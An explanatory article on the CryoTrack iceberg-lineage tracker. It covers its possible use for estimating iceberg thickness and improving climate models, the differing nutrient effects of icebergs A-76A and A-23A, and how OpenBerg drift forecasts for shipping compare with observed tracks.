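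An iceberg's lineage could help researchers estimate its thickness if it is tabular. A new tabular iceberg is about as thick as the front of the ice shelf it came from, and Olivé Abelló's team has used ice-shelf thickness to improve the simulated icebergs in NEMO. If CryoTrack could trace a fragment back to its ice shelf, researchers would have a starting thickness for it. They would then have to subtract the ice lost to melting, using a melt rate from a model or from altimeter measurements taken as the iceberg drifted.

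### Has CryoTrack filled the "blind spot"?

No published model appears to have used CryoTrack's lineages by early December 2026. Evans and colleagues say their tracker could support models of fresh water and calving after tests in Antarctica. Kubny's report that the data already feed into NEMO therefore seems premature. Kostov and colleagues, including CryoTrack co-creator Andrew Fleming, improved how NEMO represents icebergs, but they relied on seabed surveys and satellite images.

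The scientists who told AFP of a "major blind spot" were right that there is a gap. England and colleagues noted in 2020 that the current generation of climate models had no large tabular icebergs, and Huth and colleagues reported much the same in 2022. Missing data are only one reason, because most models also assume that an iceberg is smaller than an ocean grid cell, and until recently they had no good way to simulate one breaking up. CryoTrack could help supply the data, especially on what happens to the fragments, but it has not yet improved a climate prediction.

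### The same ice, a different effect

Accurate data on the amount and location of meltwater would not be enough for a model to predict the effects on marine life. For example, A-76A had large phytoplankton blooms, while A-23A had no measurable effect. According to Plymouth Marine Laboratory, British research ships encountered A-76A less than two years after it had calved and A-23A 37 years after.

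The researchers think A-76A fed the blooms with nutrients from its ice and with nitrogen, phosphorus and iron that the rising meltwater drew up. A-23A may still have contained some nutrients, but it was not melting fast enough to cause a bloom. Michael Meredith of the British Antarctic Survey said that such differences make each iceberg's role in the carbon cycle much harder to predict.

A model that adds the same nutrients for every tonne of meltwater would be wrong for at least one of these icebergs. A lineage could supply part of the missing history, such as an iceberg's age and time aground, and help researchers choose which icebergs to sample. But with only two icebergs, each sampled during a single encounter, nobody can yet say how much of the difference was due to age, the decades aground or water conditions at the time.

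### Past paths and forecasts for ships

For shipping, Evans and colleagues point to CryoTrack's ability to track the same iceberg over several time steps, which gives forecasters its recent path. They do not claim that CryoTrack predicts where the iceberg will go next. Predicting that also requires forecasts of winds and currents.

Suppose an iceberg has been drifting east at 0.20 metres a second, which would take it 17 kilometres in the next day. The wind has been blowing from the west at 5 metres a second. England and colleagues explain that small icebergs in strong winds move at about 2% of the wind speed on top of the current, so the wind accounts for 0.10 metres a second and the current for the other 0.10. If forecasters expect the wind to double, the iceberg should speed up to 0.30 metres a second and travel 26 kilometres in the day.

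One way to forecast an iceberg's drift is to estimate the current from its past path. An older version of the OpenBerg program has a similar option, according to OpenDrift's *openberg_old*. It subtracts the effect of the wind from an observed track and treats the remaining movement as the current. CryoTrack could supply the track, but two outlines a fortnight apart would give only the average current over those two weeks.

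The newer OpenBerg is free software that simulates how icebergs drift and melt. It is part of ACCIBERG, an EU-funded project led by the Nansen Environmental and Remote Sensing Center in Norway. The user enters an iceberg's position and size, and the program predicts its path from data on wind, currents, waves and sea ice. ACCIBERG planned to provide maps of risky areas and, on request, forecast paths for individual icebergs, mainly for the next few days. Norway's weather service, MET Norway, added OpenBerg to its operational drift service in January 2026, where registered users can run it; CryoTrack has no comparable service.

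Forecasting an iceberg's path is difficult even with good software. Herrmannsdörfer and Yang (2025), in *Impact of environmental input on iceberg drift simulations for an exemplary trajectory*, tested OpenBerg on an iceberg that satellites had followed for nine days in the Barents Sea in September 2023. They ran the program with 32 combinations of settings and data on wind and currents. The real iceberg ended up 75 kilometres from where it had started, and the simulated icebergs finished an average of 36 kilometres from the real one's final position.

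Changing the wind data alone cut the average distance the simulated icebergs travelled from 75 kilometres to 44. The best run ended 8 kilometres from the real iceberg, but a forecaster could not have known in advance which run that would be. The real iceberg turned sharply on the seventh day, and only 22% of the simulations made a similar turn that day. Herrmannsdörfer and Yang had to switch off the push of the waves because it made the results much worse. They think better data on ocean currents and more realistic wave forces are most likely to improve the simulations, but CryoTrack would provide neither. The study covered only one iceberg, so the errors could be quite different elsewhere.

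CryoTrack could be more useful for checking forecasts afterwards. ACCIBERG calls tracks from satellite tags on icebergs vital for this, but companies, universities and public bodies each hold some of the data. The project has therefore put its own tags on icebergs off Greenland. CryoTrack could add tracks of many untagged icebergs, although with far fewer positions each. These tracks would suit large icebergs that drift for months, which ACCIBERG also wants to forecast. In August 2026 ACCIBERG reported that OpenBerg was being used to track a huge iceberg off Greenland.

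After a break-up, forecasters could use CryoTrack to learn that one iceberg had become several and that each piece needed its own forecast. They would need to know where every piece was, but not which iceberg it came from. Detection matters more than lineage to a ship's crew, because they could hit an iceberg that is missing from the chart. The smallest ice islands in CryoTrack's Greenland test had about 17 times the area of the iceberg in the Barents Sea test, which was only about 81 metres long and 72 metres wide.
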